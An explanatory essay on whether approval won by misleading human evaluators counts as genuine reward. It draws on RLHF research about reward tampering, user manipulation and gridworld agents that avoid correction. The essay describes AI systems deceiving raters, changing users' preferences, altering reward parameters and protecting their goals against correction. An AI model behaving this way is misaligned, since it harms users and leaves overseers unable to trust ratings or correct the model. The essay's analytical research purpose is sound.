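# Approval obtained by misleading human evaluators: is it genuine reward?

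## Intended reward, human ratings and the signal used in training

Developers of AI systems often have no formula for what they want a system to do. They can instead ask people to judge its behaviour and train it to earn good judgements, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its weakness is that a system can also earn good judgements by misleading the people who give them. In an early example from 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using people's comparisons between short video clips of its behaviour. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, so that it looked to viewers as if it was holding the ball.

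The original account of the hand and the ball is in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post that announced the work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, describes the method but doesn't mention the hand, although Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, credit the clip to that paper. The evaluators saw a flat picture of a three-dimensional scene and had no good way to judge depth. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that people could see how far the hand was from the ball.

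The researchers wanted the hand to grasp a ball. People watched two clips and reported which looked more like a grasp. The training algorithm maximised a computed prediction of those reports, and did not directly maximise either the reports or successful grasps.

### How training on human judgements works

In reinforcement learning, an agent (the program that makes the decisions) observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward, and repeats this many thousands of times. The rule that turns its observations into actions is called its policy, which in modern systems is a neural network. After each batch of attempts, the training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions followed by more total reward become more likely, regardless of what produced the reward.

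Somebody has to supply the reward. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. A backflip is harder to reward because people can recognise one more easily than they can define it. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a formula to get a simulated robot to perform a backflip. The result was less elegant than the backflip they got from about 900 human comparisons, which took an evaluator less than an hour.

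They cannot watch everything, though. While the evaluator was giving that hour of attention, the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. Christiano and colleagues therefore put a stand-in between the person and the agent. This is the reward model, a second neural network that learns to predict how a person would judge a piece of behaviour. Three processes run side by side:

- The policy acts, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to maximise the score that the reward model predicts.
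- Software picks pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and sends them to a person, who marks one as better, calls a tie or declines to compare them.
- A fitting procedure adjusts the reward model until its scores account for the choices people have made so far.

The fitting rests on a simple formula. The reward model scores each moment of a clip and adds up the scores. If the two totals are A and B, the predicted probability that a person prefers the clip with total A is

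e^A / (e^A + e^B).

If two options have equal total scores, each has a predicted 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring option's chance to about 73 per cent, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88 per cent. The procedure looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for human error by assuming a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random.

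That allowance corrects for a distracted evaluator, but not for the robot hand. If people consistently prefer clips in which the hand blocks their view of the ball, the scores that best fit their choices will be high for blocking the view. The behavior presumably began by accident, when an attempt that happened to end with the hand in the line of sight looked like a success and won its comparison. The reward model then scored similar positions higher, and reinforcement learning made them more common. None of this requires the policy to represent a camera or a viewer, or to intend anything.

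RLHF for language models follows the same pattern. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe. Developers start with a model that continues text and train it on examples of questions with good answers. Next they collect people's preferences between pairs of answers and fit a reward model to them, usually by adapting the same language model to output a single number. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards whatever scored well. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", and developers commonly add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because optimising hard for a proxy tends to go wrong.

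Developers no longer rely only on RLHF for this later training. When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, they also train directly on the result of the check. The training signal for style and other qualities that are hard to quantify still comes from human preferences.

### Three rewards

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) has a useful notation for the quantities that differed in the robot hand example.

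R* is the reward the developers want the system to earn, such as the correctness of an answer. Establishing it usually takes experts, often several working without a time limit. That is far too expensive to do for every output in training, or even for large-scale testing.

R-human is the rating that developers actually collect, typically from one person with limited time. It costs much less but is less faithful, since people in a hurry rely on shortcuts, overlook subtle errors, and tend to approve of answers that are assertive, flattering or long.

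R-train is the score used in training, usually the output of a reward model. Computing it requires no human, so a training run can use it as often as needed. But developers derive it from R-human, so the data the reward model learned from includes whatever fooled the raters. The reward model may also add errors of its own, because it has to extrapolate to outputs unlike any that people rated and may do this badly.

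Each step down from R* saves money and loses some accuracy. But people have to measure R* too, so our knowledge of it is less certain than the notation suggests. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which evaluators had unlimited time to check summaries written by a model and still missed more than half of the critical errors. On a hard enough task, the best available measurement of R* may be just a slower version of R-human. R* is still meaningful, because a program either fails on some input or it doesn't, whether or not an expert has found that input.

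The theoretical literature uses a coarser distinction. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) separates the intended reward, which encourages the task the designers have in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives. Intended reward corresponds to R*. The counterpart of observed reward here is observed feedback, the rating that reaches the learning algorithm, whatever caused it. Some formal models describe the gap between intended reward and observed feedback with a corruption function, which may alter feedback on its way to the agent.

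### High scores without the task

A system can collect a high R-train without doing what its designers wanted, and it matters a good deal how.

Sometimes a system exploits a flaw in the reward model that any human would spot. Christiano and colleagues ran a version of their method in which the reward model learned only from comparisons gathered at the start of training. On the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it kept up extremely long volleys. Wen and colleagues give an older example from text, in which a system trained to write summaries, with an automatic score as its reward, produced summaries that scored well but were barely readable.

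The robot hand's behaviour scored well with the reward model because it looked right to people. This is an example of misled approval, a high rating that a system gets by causing the evaluator to hold a false belief or by manipulating the evaluator's judgement in some other way.

A system might also alter the machinery that computes or records the score. Everitt and colleagues call this reward tampering. They mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves in the game. A capable agent could in principle use it to set the score directly. They also imagine an agent that receives updates from its manufacturer and designs its own update, with a reward function that always returns the maximum. In such cases the score doesn't depend on an evaluator's opinion, and there may be no evaluator.

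| How the system gets the score | R-train | R-human | R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits an obvious flaw in the reward model | high | low | low |
| Misleads the evaluator | high | high | low |
| Alters the machinery | high | irrelevant | usually low |

Approval obtained by misleading an evaluator differs from an ordinary mistake, because a tired or careless evaluator will approve some bad answers even when the system does nothing to mislead them. It also differs from approval that reflects what the evaluator really prefers, even when that preference is a bad one.

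The border with tampering is harder to draw, and sources disagree about where it lies. Krakovna and colleagues list the robot hand under specification gaming, their term for behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective but not its purpose. They also point out that an objective always has some physical form, such as a reward function on a computer or preferences in a person's head, and that an agent acting in the real world might manipulate it. For example, a system that directs traffic can earn high reward either by satisfying its users with useful directions or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. Everitt and colleagues likewise count feedback tampering, an agent's improper influence on the feedback that trains or updates its reward function, as a form of reward tampering.

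On one view, the evaluator is part of the mechanism that produces the reward, and misleading the evaluator interferes with that mechanism. On the other, the evaluator is a judge, and a misleading performance is a poor one that the judge scored too high. Someone who holds the first view would try to reduce the agent's influence over the evaluator, while someone who holds the second would try to improve how well the evaluator can see the behaviour.

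### Why misled approval is hard to notice

People tend to catch an obvious flaw in a reward model because they can see that the output is bad and reject it. Wen and colleagues therefore regard this kind of exploitation as the less harmful kind. Further comparisons then correct the reward model. Christiano and colleagues concluded from their Pong experiments that human feedback has to continue throughout training.

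Adding more raters can make things worse when the approval comes from misleading them. People who watch the behaviour through the same camera make the same mistake, and the reward model becomes more confident in it. Averaging over many raters removes errors that differ from one person to the next, but not an error they all share.

Checks outside training may not help if they also rely on human judgement. Developers commonly use human ratings to decide whether a model has improved, so the same error can raise both the training score and the test score. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, approval rose after RLHF while correctness barely changed. Developers also read a few outputs to look for problems, which works well for catching unreadable summaries. But as Wen and colleagues point out, developers are people, and whatever misled the raters can mislead them too.

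Misleading a person, however, should be harder for a system to learn than exploiting a reward model, because training exposes the policy to R-train but not to R-human. A trick it learns from the reward model's scores still has to work on people. Wen and colleagues make this point, but also give a reason to expect some tricks to carry over. The reward model learned from people, so if rhetoric sways people, it may well sway the reward model too.

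The robot hand was an easy case because the simulator held the exact positions of the hand and the ball, so the result could be checked without relying on how the scene looked. A long answer to a difficult question comes with no such record. Casper and colleagues make a similar division. They treat an evaluator's limited view as a tractable problem, which better methods could address within RLHF, and use the robot hand as an example. They separately list the fact that humans can be misled as a fundamental limitation, by which they mean that overcoming it would take a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. They admit that the distinction is not sharp. White lines solved the problem for the hand, but the equivalent for an argument is not obvious.

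The designers chose human ratings as their signal because they had no direct access to R*. On one reading, they thereby accepted whatever the raters said, so a high rating is reward however the system obtained it. On another, they wanted the ratings only as evidence about R*, and a rating obtained by misleading the rater is false evidence. The training algorithm receives the same number on either reading. If the second reading is right, it is still an open question what training should do about ratings obtained this way.

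## An assistant that influences its user's ratings: do those ratings count as reward?

The robot hand misled people about one fact, which could be checked in the simulator. A personal assistant that works for someone over many months could also change what that person wants. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses such an assistant as its main example of an agent that can influence its own feedback.

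The assistant's developers want it to be useful, so they ask the user how satisfied she is and train it on her answers. Suppose it gets her hooked on addictive games. Her wants become easier to predict and therefore easier to satisfy, and her ratings go up, although she might not have agreed to this beforehand. The assistant could also persuade her that the services it can easily automate are the most important ones, or that she shouldn't trust sources likely to criticise it. Kumar and colleagues call the general difficulty the tampering problem. People have to communicate an objective to an agent, and the agent may be able to influence every means of doing so.

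The assistant is hypothetical, but there is some evidence that software can change people's ratings. Kumar and colleagues cite 2013 work by Adomavicius and colleagues in which recommendation algorithms significantly changed how much people said they enjoyed films and jokes. They also note that most large experiments on recommendation algorithms and political polarisation had found fairly mild effects, some in each direction.

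### The corrupt feedback MDP

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP specifies the states of the world, the actions the agent can take, the probability that an action in one state leads to another, and the reward for each action in each state. In a standard MDP, the agent always receives the reward that the task specifies and cannot interfere with it. Kumar and colleagues call this the secure feedback assumption. The assumption is reasonable for a simulated game, where the score is computed outside the simulated world, but it fails for the assistant because the person who gives the ratings is part of the world it acts on.

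A corrupt feedback MDP (CFMDP) drops the assumption. Applied to the assistant, the model has these parts:

- The state s covers everything relevant about the world, including the user's mood, her habits and the information she has.
- The action a is what the assistant does, such as sending a message.
- The true reward r(s, a) is how satisfied the user would be with that action according to her "idealized preferences prior to any manipulation".
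- The query k is what the assistant asks her to judge. In ordinary reinforcement learning this is the action it has just taken. It could also be an action that the assistant is only considering, and decoupled-approval algorithms make use of that freedom.
- The feedback function δ(s, k) gives her answer before anything has distorted it. A developer who uses ordinary reinforcement learning sets it equal to the true reward of the action.
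- The corruption function c turns that answer into the one the assistant receives.

If s' is the state of the world after the action, then

observed feedback = c(s', k, δ(s, k)).

The assistant's action helps determine s', which in turn helps determine the rating. An action can therefore earn a high rating through its effect on the user, even if it is of little or no use to her.

Suppose ratings run from 0 to 10. Running an errand has a true reward of 7 and doesn't change the user, so the assistant receives a 7. Recommending an addictive game has a true reward of 2, but it leaves the user eager to play again, and in that state she reports a 9. In symbols, c(s', k, 2) = 9. The training algorithm therefore makes game recommendations more common. The user may also stay hooked, in which case her later ratings will be inaccurate even if the assistant never mentions the game again.

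Real users don't first settle on a rating of 2 and then have it changed to a 9 on the way to the computer, but Kumar and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter for the model. Altering the process that produces the feedback has the same result as altering each rating separately, provided that the agent observes the same ratings. One corruption function can therefore represent both a passing bias in what the user reports and a lasting change in what she prefers. This keeps the mathematics simple, but it groups false beliefs and changed desires together, and they turn out to need different treatment.

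The model also excludes the possibility that the developers asked for the wrong thing. Kumar and colleagues assume that the feedback would be accurate if nothing corrupted it, so that they can study tampering by itself.

### Reward as evaluation and reward as feedback

In an ordinary MDP the reward does two jobs. It measures how well the agent performs the intended task, and it supplies the information from which the agent learns. Kumar and colleagues give these jobs to different people. An environment designer sets the task, and with it the true reward. An agent designer chooses what feedback to train on, which might be ratings but could equally be demonstrations. This is why the CFMDP includes the corruption function, as a fact about the world, but leaves the feedback function out, as a choice for the agent designer. Their comparison comes out as follows:

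| | True reward | Feedback signal |
|---|---|---|
| Who defines it | environment designer | agent designer |
| Specifies the intended task | yes | not definitively |
| Serves for evaluation | yes | no |
| Agent designer knows it | yes | yes |
| Serves for learning | no | yes |
| Agent can see it | no | yes |
| Agent can influence it | no | yes |
| Computer can calculate it efficiently | possibly only in simulation | yes |

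A designer may try to get around the division between true reward and feedback by writing a program that approximates the true reward and training the agent on the program's output. But that output is another feedback signal, and the agent may be able to influence it like any other.

The claim that the agent designer knows the true reward is more accurate in some settings than in others. In REALab, a simulator that stores feedback in movable blocks, the true reward is something like a count of apples. The assistant's developers know the true reward only in the sense that they can define it as "idealized preferences", and they cannot look up its value for a particular user at a particular time.

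Theories that model people and animals as reinforcement learners face a related difficulty. De Font Reaulx describes two opposing demands on whatever serves as reward in us. It should be simple enough to supply update signals, and it should have basic value for the agent. For the assistant, ratings meet the first demand and the idealized preferences meet the second.

### Was the 9 a reward?

As a description of the algorithm, it is correct to say that the ratings were reward, because the developers chose ratings as the reward and the assistant collected high ones. This answer also puts the responsibility on the people who chose the signal. Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, makes a similar point about an imagined machine that kills people to protect its source of reward, which he says does exactly what its programmers told it to do. But if the reward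 is only the rating, the developers cannot describe what went wrong, and they have to count the assistant that recommends games as better than the one that runs errands. In a post that introduced their work, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues wrote that "but the agent maximized its given reward function" typically assumes the wrong framing. They treat the true reward as separate from the feedback, so a developer can accept that the agent maximised its feedback and still say that it failed at the task.

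A better defence of the 9 appeals to the user's authority. She likes the game now and sincerely says so, and perhaps nobody else is entitled to overrule her. This is a serious argument, but it supports respecting her preferences without giving any special weight to the rating itself. It wouldn't justify a 9 she gave because the assistant had lied to her.

On another view, the rating is evidence about how well the assistant did. A 9 is then evidence of good help only if it is more likely after good help than after bad help. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that good help earns a 9 in 80 per cent of cases and bad help in 20 per cent, and that the developers start out thinking the two equally likely. After seeing a 9, they should be 80 per cent confident that the help was good. If the assistant learns to hook its users, so that bad help also earns a 9 in 80 per cent of cases, a 9 should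 leave the developers at 50 per cent, where they began. Misled approval is therefore bad evidence, and a learner that treated ratings as evidence would gain nothing by producing it.

The two percentages are hard to determine. Kumar and colleagues point out that a designer has to choose them in advance. They cannot be estimated from data, because nobody observes the true reward that the ratings are supposed to indicate. If the designer gets them wrong, the agent may exploit the error. Many common versions of this approach also assume that ratings relate to true reward in the same way in every state, but the assistant can change that relation. This answer also needs an account of what the true reward is, because it treats ratings as evidence of it.

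The usual candidate for the true reward is the approval the user would give if she were well informed and nobody had manipulated her. This is roughly what Kumar and colleagues mean by idealized preferences, and it gives a sensible result for the assistant. If the user had known at the start what the game would do to her evenings, she would have given the recommendation a 2. But the definition depends on what counts as manipulation. To calculate the true reward, the designer must already know which of the assistant's effects on the user were manipulative, yet the true reward was supposed to help distinguish genuine approval from manipulated approval.

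Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, describes reward as a reinforcement schedule that strengthens whatever computations led up to it, rather than an expression of how good an outcome is. In his example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations the robot used to recognise and pick up trash. It doesn't automatically make the robot seek button presses, because those computations didn't involve the button. Turner therefore expects that trained agents will mostly come to pursue things that accompanied reward in training, and not primarily reward itself.

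On this account, a developer should ask which tendency the 9 will strengthen in the assistant. It might be a tendency to suggest something fun in the evening, or to look for whatever the user cannot put down. The two could produce the same recommendation today and quite different behaviour next month. Turner's argument does little to make misled approval less worrying, though, because an assistant that never thinks about ratings can still learn whatever behaviour earned them, as the robot hand did.

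Turner limits his claims to model-free policy-gradient methods, a family of training algorithms that includes the ones most common in RLHF when he wrote. He also says he had not yet analysed reinforcement learning on pretrained language models. That gap matters here because pretraining data usually includes a good deal about rewards and ratings, and reinforcement learning could strengthen whatever reasoning about them the model already does.

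These answers conflict less than they appear to, because they address different questions. Turner describes what a rating does to the network, but he also wants developers to reinforce the right computations, and they need a standard other than the rating to know which those are. The informed and unmanipulated user is an attempt at such a standard, and on the evidential view, a rating can be evidence of whether it is met. Taken together, these views imply that the 9 was a training signal with all the usual effects, but a poor indication of what the developers were trying to reward. We should therefore reject the claim that the assistant simply did its job.

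### Counterfeit utility

The 9 could be called counterfeit, a term that goes back in this field to *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008). That paper argued that very different AI systems would develop some of the same tendencies. *A short critique of Omohundro's Basic AI Drives* lists preventing counterfeit utility as one of them, where utility is a number that ranks outcomes by how much an agent wants them.

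Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) describes a chess robot with an internal register that records how many games it has won. If the robot's goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can increase the number without playing chess. A false entry doesn't help it if its goal is to win games in the world. Omohundro concludes that a designer can avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of what should actually happen.

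Yampolskiy credits Omohundro with comparisons from human life. Counterfeiters get money without producing the goods and services whose value money is meant to measure, and students who cheat get grades without learning the material. Yampolskiy also repeats a case from Eurisko, a program from the late 1970s that could change its own rules. Eurisko rated each rule by how often it had contributed to something good. One rule only searched for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of rules that had proposed them, and it received a very high rating.

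Part of this applies to human approval. A rating, like a grade, is useful because it usually accompanies something else people care about. An agent that can get the rating alone has no need to provide what people care about.

But Omohundro's robot has a reason to avoid counterfeits that the assistant lacks. The robot wants to win at chess, and false entries in the register would leave it without those victories. When an assistant misleads its user, it harms her and the developers, while its training signal goes up. Omohundro's argument therefore doesn't show that capable assistants will avoid approval gained by misleading users of their own accord. His remedy is also hard to apply. The assistant's developers resorted to ratings because they couldn't write down what should actually happen.

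The comparison with money has a further weakness. A forged banknote is false because of where it came from, and an inspector can compare it with a real one. The user really did give the 9, so someone inspecting the rating would find nothing wrong with it. The fault lies in how she came to give it. A closer comparison might be a contract with an authentic signature that is defective because the signer was given a false description of it.

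Yampolskiy extends the idea to people when he warns that machines might increase their reward by manipulating their human masters. He adds that, without some external check on values, changing our values to fit the world is as valid as changing the world to fit our values. Most of us strongly prefer to change the world, but an agent could modify that preference too.

### Honest explanations change ratings too

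Influencing a user doesn't by itself make her approval counterfeit, since teachers and doctors influence people all the time and can still earn genuine approval. In an invented case, a user with one suitcase wants the cheapest trip. Flight A appears on the search page at $200, with a $60 baggage fee in the small print. Flight B costs $230 with the bag included. On her own, the user would miss the fee and book flight A. Her current assistant only lists the flights, and she gives it a 6.

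The developers test two new versions. The open version tells her about the fee, so she books flight B and rates the assistant 9. The concealing version removes the small print and congratulates her on saving $30 with flight A. She rates the assistant 9 again, and ends up paying $260. Each version raises her rating by three points by changing what she believes.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) provides a framework that helps show which tests can distinguish the two flight assistants. It gives a person a changing cognitive state, θ, which includes anything that affects how she evaluates things, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can move her from one θ to another. The AI influences her if the probable course of her cognitive states differs from what it would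 have been had the AI done nothing. Both flight assistants influence the user by this definition, so a rule against all influence would exclude the honest one too. Carroll and colleagues considered an objective with such a rule and found that in most of their examples the only optimal behaviour was to do nothing.

Asking the user at the time of booking won't help, because she gives both assistants a 9. Relying on her view before either assistant spoke isn't safe either, because that view reflects her ignorance of the fee as well as her preferences. Flight A looked $30 cheaper to her then, so the assistant that concealed the fee would be judged the better one.

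Asking her afterwards works better. Once she has paid the fee at the airport, she will probably rate the concealing assistant much lower than 9. But this depends on her finding out, and an assistant that expects a later review has a reason to prevent that. Carroll and colleagues consider the standard way of training language models on human comparisons similar to optimising a retrospective judgement. They warn that, without special measures, this training may reward a model for winning over its raters by any available means, including flattery and hiding information.

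They also propose their own test. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as having the AI do nothing. This test can give the wrong result in the flight example. If her mistaken belief about the price counts as part of θ, then one of her possible selves thinks flight B costs $30 more than it needs to. That self prefers no assistant to the honest one, so the honest assistant fails. The concealing assistant leaves her on flight A, which she would have taken without an assistant. If only the choice of flight counts, none of her possible selves considers this worse than having no assistant, so the concealing assistant passes.

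The test gives the right result if it corrects her beliefs and leaves her preferences alone. She wanted the lowest total cost throughout, and the honest assistant saved her $30 while the concealing one saved her nothing. The test should be whether she would stand by her rating if she knew the relevant facts, including what the assistant had done to get it. She would stand by the 9 she gave the honest assistant and withdraw her rating of the other.

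Developers can sometimes choose feedback that doesn't depend on the user's beliefs. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a supervisor whose inaccurate news sources lead him to approve of something he would reject if he knew better. His mistake doesn't affect his bank balance. A bank statement would immediately distinguish the two flight assistants, but it would be much less useful for judging an assistant's advice about a friendship.

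None of these checks shows whether the assistant caused the false belief. The old assistant also let the user think that flight A was cheaper, though it removed nothing from the page. Kumar and colleagues admit that they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that tampers with its feedback from one that merely fails to keep the feedback working. They can measure how far the observed feedback differs from the true feedback, but the difference could be the same in both cases. This distinction may not matter much for training, since an uninformed rating is unreliable whoever is to blame, but it matters more for deciding whether the assistant misled anyone.

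The training horizon, meaning how far into the future ratings count, also affects the two kinds of influence differently. If training takes account of next month's ratings, the assistant has a reason to be honest about the fee, because an angry customer will rate it badly. But it also has a reason to spend weeks getting a user hooked on a game. Carroll and colleagues find that, in general, long horizons can expose the delayed harms of influence, as when clickbait gradually erodes trust in a recommender, but can also give slow influence enough time to increase reward. They conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove the incentive to influence users.

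### When the preferences themselves change

The flight case has a solution because the user wanted the same thing all along and was only wrong about a price. Carroll and colleagues describe a harder case. Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training maximises her later satisfaction, and soothing her worries raises it more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her when she gave the original instruction.

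Telling Alice more facts may not resolve this. She might know everything about her diet and what the assistant did, and still prefer her new life. The informed test then gives two answers, one for Alice before the assistant influenced her and one for Alice after, with no way to choose between them.

Siding with the original Alice does not work in every case. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, a user of a therapy chatbot who at first endorses his unhealthy thought patterns. A chatbot that serves his initial preferences will encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them. Using his preferences "prior to any manipulation" avoids this problem only if someone can tell which changes in Charlie would be manipulation and which would be recovery.

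The mathematics alone can't answer the question either. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob values this at −100 at first, but once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he values each further exposure at +100. After three steps the total is positive, so a system that maximizes the sum of his ratings as he gives them will convert him. This seems plainly wrong. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can begin to look desirable if the story changes and the numbers stay the same. One could imagine, for instance, an exercise program that Bob hates at first and later values. Both stories have the same formal structure, so whatever makes one of them objectionable must come from outside that structure.

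To specify a CFMDP's true reward and corruption function, someone must first decide which changes in the user count as corruption. Researchers can then use the model to check whether a training method would reward the agent for causing those changes, but not whether the decision was correct.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives for an AI that can change its user's preferences. Each one either led to undesirable influence in some example or was too cautious to be practical. Their test of unambiguous desirability is one of the overly cautious ones, because it may permit only inaction when a person's possible selves disagree strongly. That would be a poor result for a tutor or a therapist, whose purpose is to change people. The alternative is for developers to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk being wrong. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic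 about this because people generally manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory that covers every case.

Asking users how they are willing to be influenced might help. Carroll and colleagues' framework can't directly express such preferences, and they suggest extending it so that a reward function can evaluate the change from one reward function to another. Alice's original instruction expressed a preference of this kind, because it concerned what the assistant should do if she later wanted something else. She could have added that she welcomed information about her diet but didn't want the assistant to talk her out of her worries. Trying to soothe her would then have broken an explicit rule, however satisfied she became. But if Alice later withdrew the rule, somebody would still have to decide whether that change of mind was her own.

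## A gridworld agent that gains by avoiding correction

Alice's assistant kept her satisfied by changing how she felt about her diet. An agent can also gain by avoiding a person who would correct it. Everitt and colleagues (first released in 2019, revised in 2021) built a small example of this in a gridworld, a simulated grid on which an agent moves one square at a time.

The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds there and no rocks. At each step the agent receives

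observed reward = d × (diamonds in the goal area) + r × (rocks in the goal area),

where d and r are reward parameters, each either +1 or −1. The intended setting is d = +1 and r = −1. The agent starts with the opposite setting, which pays for rocks and penalises diamonds. If it steps on the user's square, the user sets both parameters to their intended values. Each parameter also has a square of its own, and changes sign when the agent steps on it. The agent is supposed to pass the user and keep off the parameter squares, but it is free to do otherwise.

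Suppose there are one diamond and two rocks, the goal area has room for all three, and the agent has so much time that a detour costs it little. Once everything is in place, it receives the following at every step:

| What the agent does | d | r | In the goal area | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the user | +1 | −1 | one diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Walks round the user | −1 | +1 | two rocks | 2 | −2 |
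| Walks round the user and flips d | +1 | +1 | one diamond, two rocks | 3 | −1 |

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent that finds the best strategy will set both parameters to +1 and collect everything. Accepting the correction earns the least reward, even though it is the only course that does what the user wants.

Everitt and colleagues point out that you can't tell from a standard MDP whether an agent has tampered with its reward. The user's square and the parameter squares both change d and r, and only the designers' intentions make the first a correction and the second tampering.

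### Finding the incentive in a diagram

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to work out which designs give an agent a reason to tamper. A square decision node stands for a choice by the agent. A round chance node stands for something else that happens, such as where the rocks end up. A diamond-shaped utility node stands for what the agent tries to maximise, here the reward at a given step. Arrows show what may affect what, and dotted arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides.

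An agent has an instrumental goal to influence something if doing so helps it achieve its objective. Influencing X can be an instrumental goal only if X lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward, meaning that the arrows lead from the decision to X and from X to the reward. Without the first part of the path, the agent can't affect X. Without the second, it would gain nothing by affecting X. The gridworld has two such paths:

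- action → position of the rocks and diamonds → reward
- action → reward parameters → reward

The user wants the agent to earn its reward by the first path, so a remedy has to block the second path without affecting the first.

A diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but cannot prove that the agent has one, because an arrow shows that an effect is possible but not its size or direction. If the reward function already gave the maximum for every arrangement of objects, the second path would still exist, but the agent would gain nothing by using it. Finding no path is therefore more informative than finding one, but if the designers overlook an arrow, they may wrongly declare an agent safe.

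### Planning with today's reward

An ordinary agent plans for the reward it will actually receive, under whatever parameters are then in force. If S_t is the arrangement of objects at step t, then at step k it maximises the sum over later steps of

R(S_t; d_t, r_t).

Current-reward optimisation replaces this with

R(S_t; d_k, r_k).

The agent still predicts what each plan would do to the objects, but scores the result with the current parameters, so a plan gains nothing by flipping d later. To do this, the agent must be able to look up the reward for an imagined situation, whereas an ordinary agent only receives a number after the fact. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to a 2007 paper by Schmidhuber on agents that can rewrite their own source code.

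Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, tested this in a variant of the grid where the reward starts out correct. The agent can push a word on the grid to make rocks give reward instead of diamonds, and rocks outnumber diamonds. A standard agent quickly learned to tamper. The current-reward agent didn't. It collected less observed reward but did much better at gathering diamonds. This is good evidence that the method protects a correct reward, but in the original grid the reward starts out wrong.

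The result depends on how the agent treats its own future choices. After a correction, it will choose by the new parameters and may undo its earlier work, for example by clearing rocks out of the goal area to make room for diamonds. This is called time inconsistency, and Everitt and colleagues describe two versions of the agent that handle it differently.

One version of the agent takes the inconsistency into account. It predicts that meeting the user will make it collect diamonds later, which is bad by its current parameters, so it avoids the user, leaves the parameter squares alone and gathers rocks. With the numbers above, its intended reward is −2, which is worse than the ordinary agent's −1. This version protects its existing goals, as Omohundro had argued AI systems would tend to do.

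The other version ignores the inconsistency. It plans as if it will keep choosing by today's parameters, even if they change. A correction therefore doesn't change the value of any plan, and the agent has no reason to avoid the user. The user stands on the short way out of the agent's starting corner, so the agent gets corrected as it walks past and gathers diamonds as intended.

That success depends partly on the layout, because the agent has no reason to seek the user out either. If she stood a few squares to the side of its route, it would pass her by and gather rocks. In the 2019 version of their paper, Everitt and colleagues call an agent weakly corrigible if it has no incentive to prevent correction. A strongly corrigible agent must also have incentives to keep correction possible, for example by repairing a broken communication channel, and to avoid changes that would be hard to reverse.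 An agent that ignores time inconsistency is at most weakly corrigible.

Both versions also assume that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read the function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. Both also assume that the reward depends on the state of the world and not on the parameters themselves. The version that takes time inconsistency into account further assumes that the parameters carry no information about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent might alter them to see how the user reacts.

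### Learning that the agent cannot steer

An agent that ignores time inconsistency cannot prepare for a correction, even one it could easily predict. Another approach treats corrections as evidence about what the user wants and tries to ensure that the agent can't choose what it will learn. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) define this property in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, using the example of a child who asks a parent what career to pursue. A parent will answer either "banker" or "doctor", and the child adopts the answer as the goal. Banking gives a reward of 10 because it is easier to succeed in, while medicine gives 1.

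Suppose first that the parents always agree, but the child doesn't know on what. Asking either parent then only reveals a fact that was already settled. This kind of learning is uninfluenceable, because the environment alone determines the reward function.

If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's behaviour can change its expected result. An agent will even give up reward to rig the process. If asking the mother loses the child one point under either career, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1.

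An agent can still manipulate its reward when the expected result is fixed. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program that plays white or black depending on a coin flip and is rewarded if its side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the rewards. Either way, it has a 50 per cent chance of being rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap it is always rewarded for losing, which is much easier to do on purpose than winning. A developer who checked only the average result would not notice that the program had reversed its task.

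Armstrong and colleagues simulate the child as an agent in a small grid, with the parents on either side, money (for banking) above and a stethoscope (for medicine) below. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. Until the agent asks a parent, it treats the two careers as equally likely to be the right one. When both parents would say "doctor", the trained agent goes straight to the money without asking. It receives a reward of 10/2 − 0.1 = 4.9, though the correct reward is −0.1. The agent has learned enough in training to predict the parents' answer, but its reward changes only if it hears that answer, so, like the rock collector, it gains by avoiding a correction it could foresee.

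### Direct learning of the intended reward

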